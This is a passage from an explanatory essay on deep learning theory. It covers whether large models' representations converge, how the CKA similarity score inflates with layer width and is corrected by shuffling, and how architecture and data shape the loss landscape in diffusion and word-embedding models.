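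### Apparent convergence in large models

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks' representations are converging on a common statistical model of reality. If so, a network trained on pictures and one trained on text should organise the things they represent in increasingly similar ways. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity, because wider or deeper networks can score higher even when their representations are no more alike.

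A calculation with random numbers shows how width can do this. Fill two layers of $d$ units with independent random activations for $n$ inputs. They have nothing in common, but their CKA score is on average about

$$\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, CKA is about 0.09 between two layers of 100 units and about 0.91 between two layers of 10,000 units. As a layer gets wider, its activations for different inputs become nearly perpendicular to each other, and CKA is higher when both layers have this property.

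Gröger and colleagues correct for such effects by comparing each score with those obtained after randomly shuffling which activations in the second network go with which input. Shuffling removes any real correspondence, so the remaining score is what size alone can produce. In the random example, the average score after shuffling is still 0.91, so the high original score is not evidence of a real correspondence.

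After this correction, the convergence found with global measures largely disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still showed significant agreement on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, two networks might both place a picture or description of a cat near one of a dog, but one might place them much closer together than the other. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

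Even that agreement would be weak evidence about learning from limited data. Developers train large models on enormous collections, often from the same parts of the internet, so the models share many examples. Pictures and captions also describe the same things, which gives image and language models a shared source even when their files don't overlap. Released models usually differ in architecture, data and training all at once. A correlation between size and similarity can't show which difference matters, or whether the models would still agree if trained on a thousandth of the data. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary one factor at a time and compare the networks with a corrected score.

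### What shapes the landscape, and what lies outside it

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, in which they include the starting weights. Only the first three shape the loss landscape. Changing the architecture or data can therefore reveal what gives the landscape its shape, but can't by itself reveal a cause outside it. Changing the starting weights, as Mingard and colleagues did, could reveal such a cause.

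Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet is a clear case of architecture shaping the landscape. Because each output depends on a limited part of the image, no setting of the weights can reproduce the memorising denoiser, so a different function achieves the lowest available loss. The UNet is harder to classify because it can use the whole image but behaves as though it used small patches for most of the process. It may not have enough weights to represent a better solution, or better solutions may occupy too little volume in weight space for training to find them. Either explanation would be based on the landscape. If the path that training takes keeps the network away from better solutions, the cause is at least partly outside the landscape.

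Lukoianov and colleagues' edited photographs show that the data also shape the landscape, since the edits changed only the data. Refinetti and colleagues' experiment involves both the landscape and the path training takes through it. The real images and the artificial datasets gave the network four different landscapes, and the early results were nearly the same on all of them. The averages and covariances presumably shape the region that training crosses first, but where training starts is part of the learning rule.

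Word embedding models can arrange the months in a circle, which shows how data can explain a feature through the loss landscape. Such a model depends on its text only through word counts, so the calendar can affect its features only through the loss. The landscape therefore contains the explanation for the circle, but the explanation is easier to find in the text. Karkada and colleagues calculated the circle from the word counts and the form of the model, without exploring the landscape.
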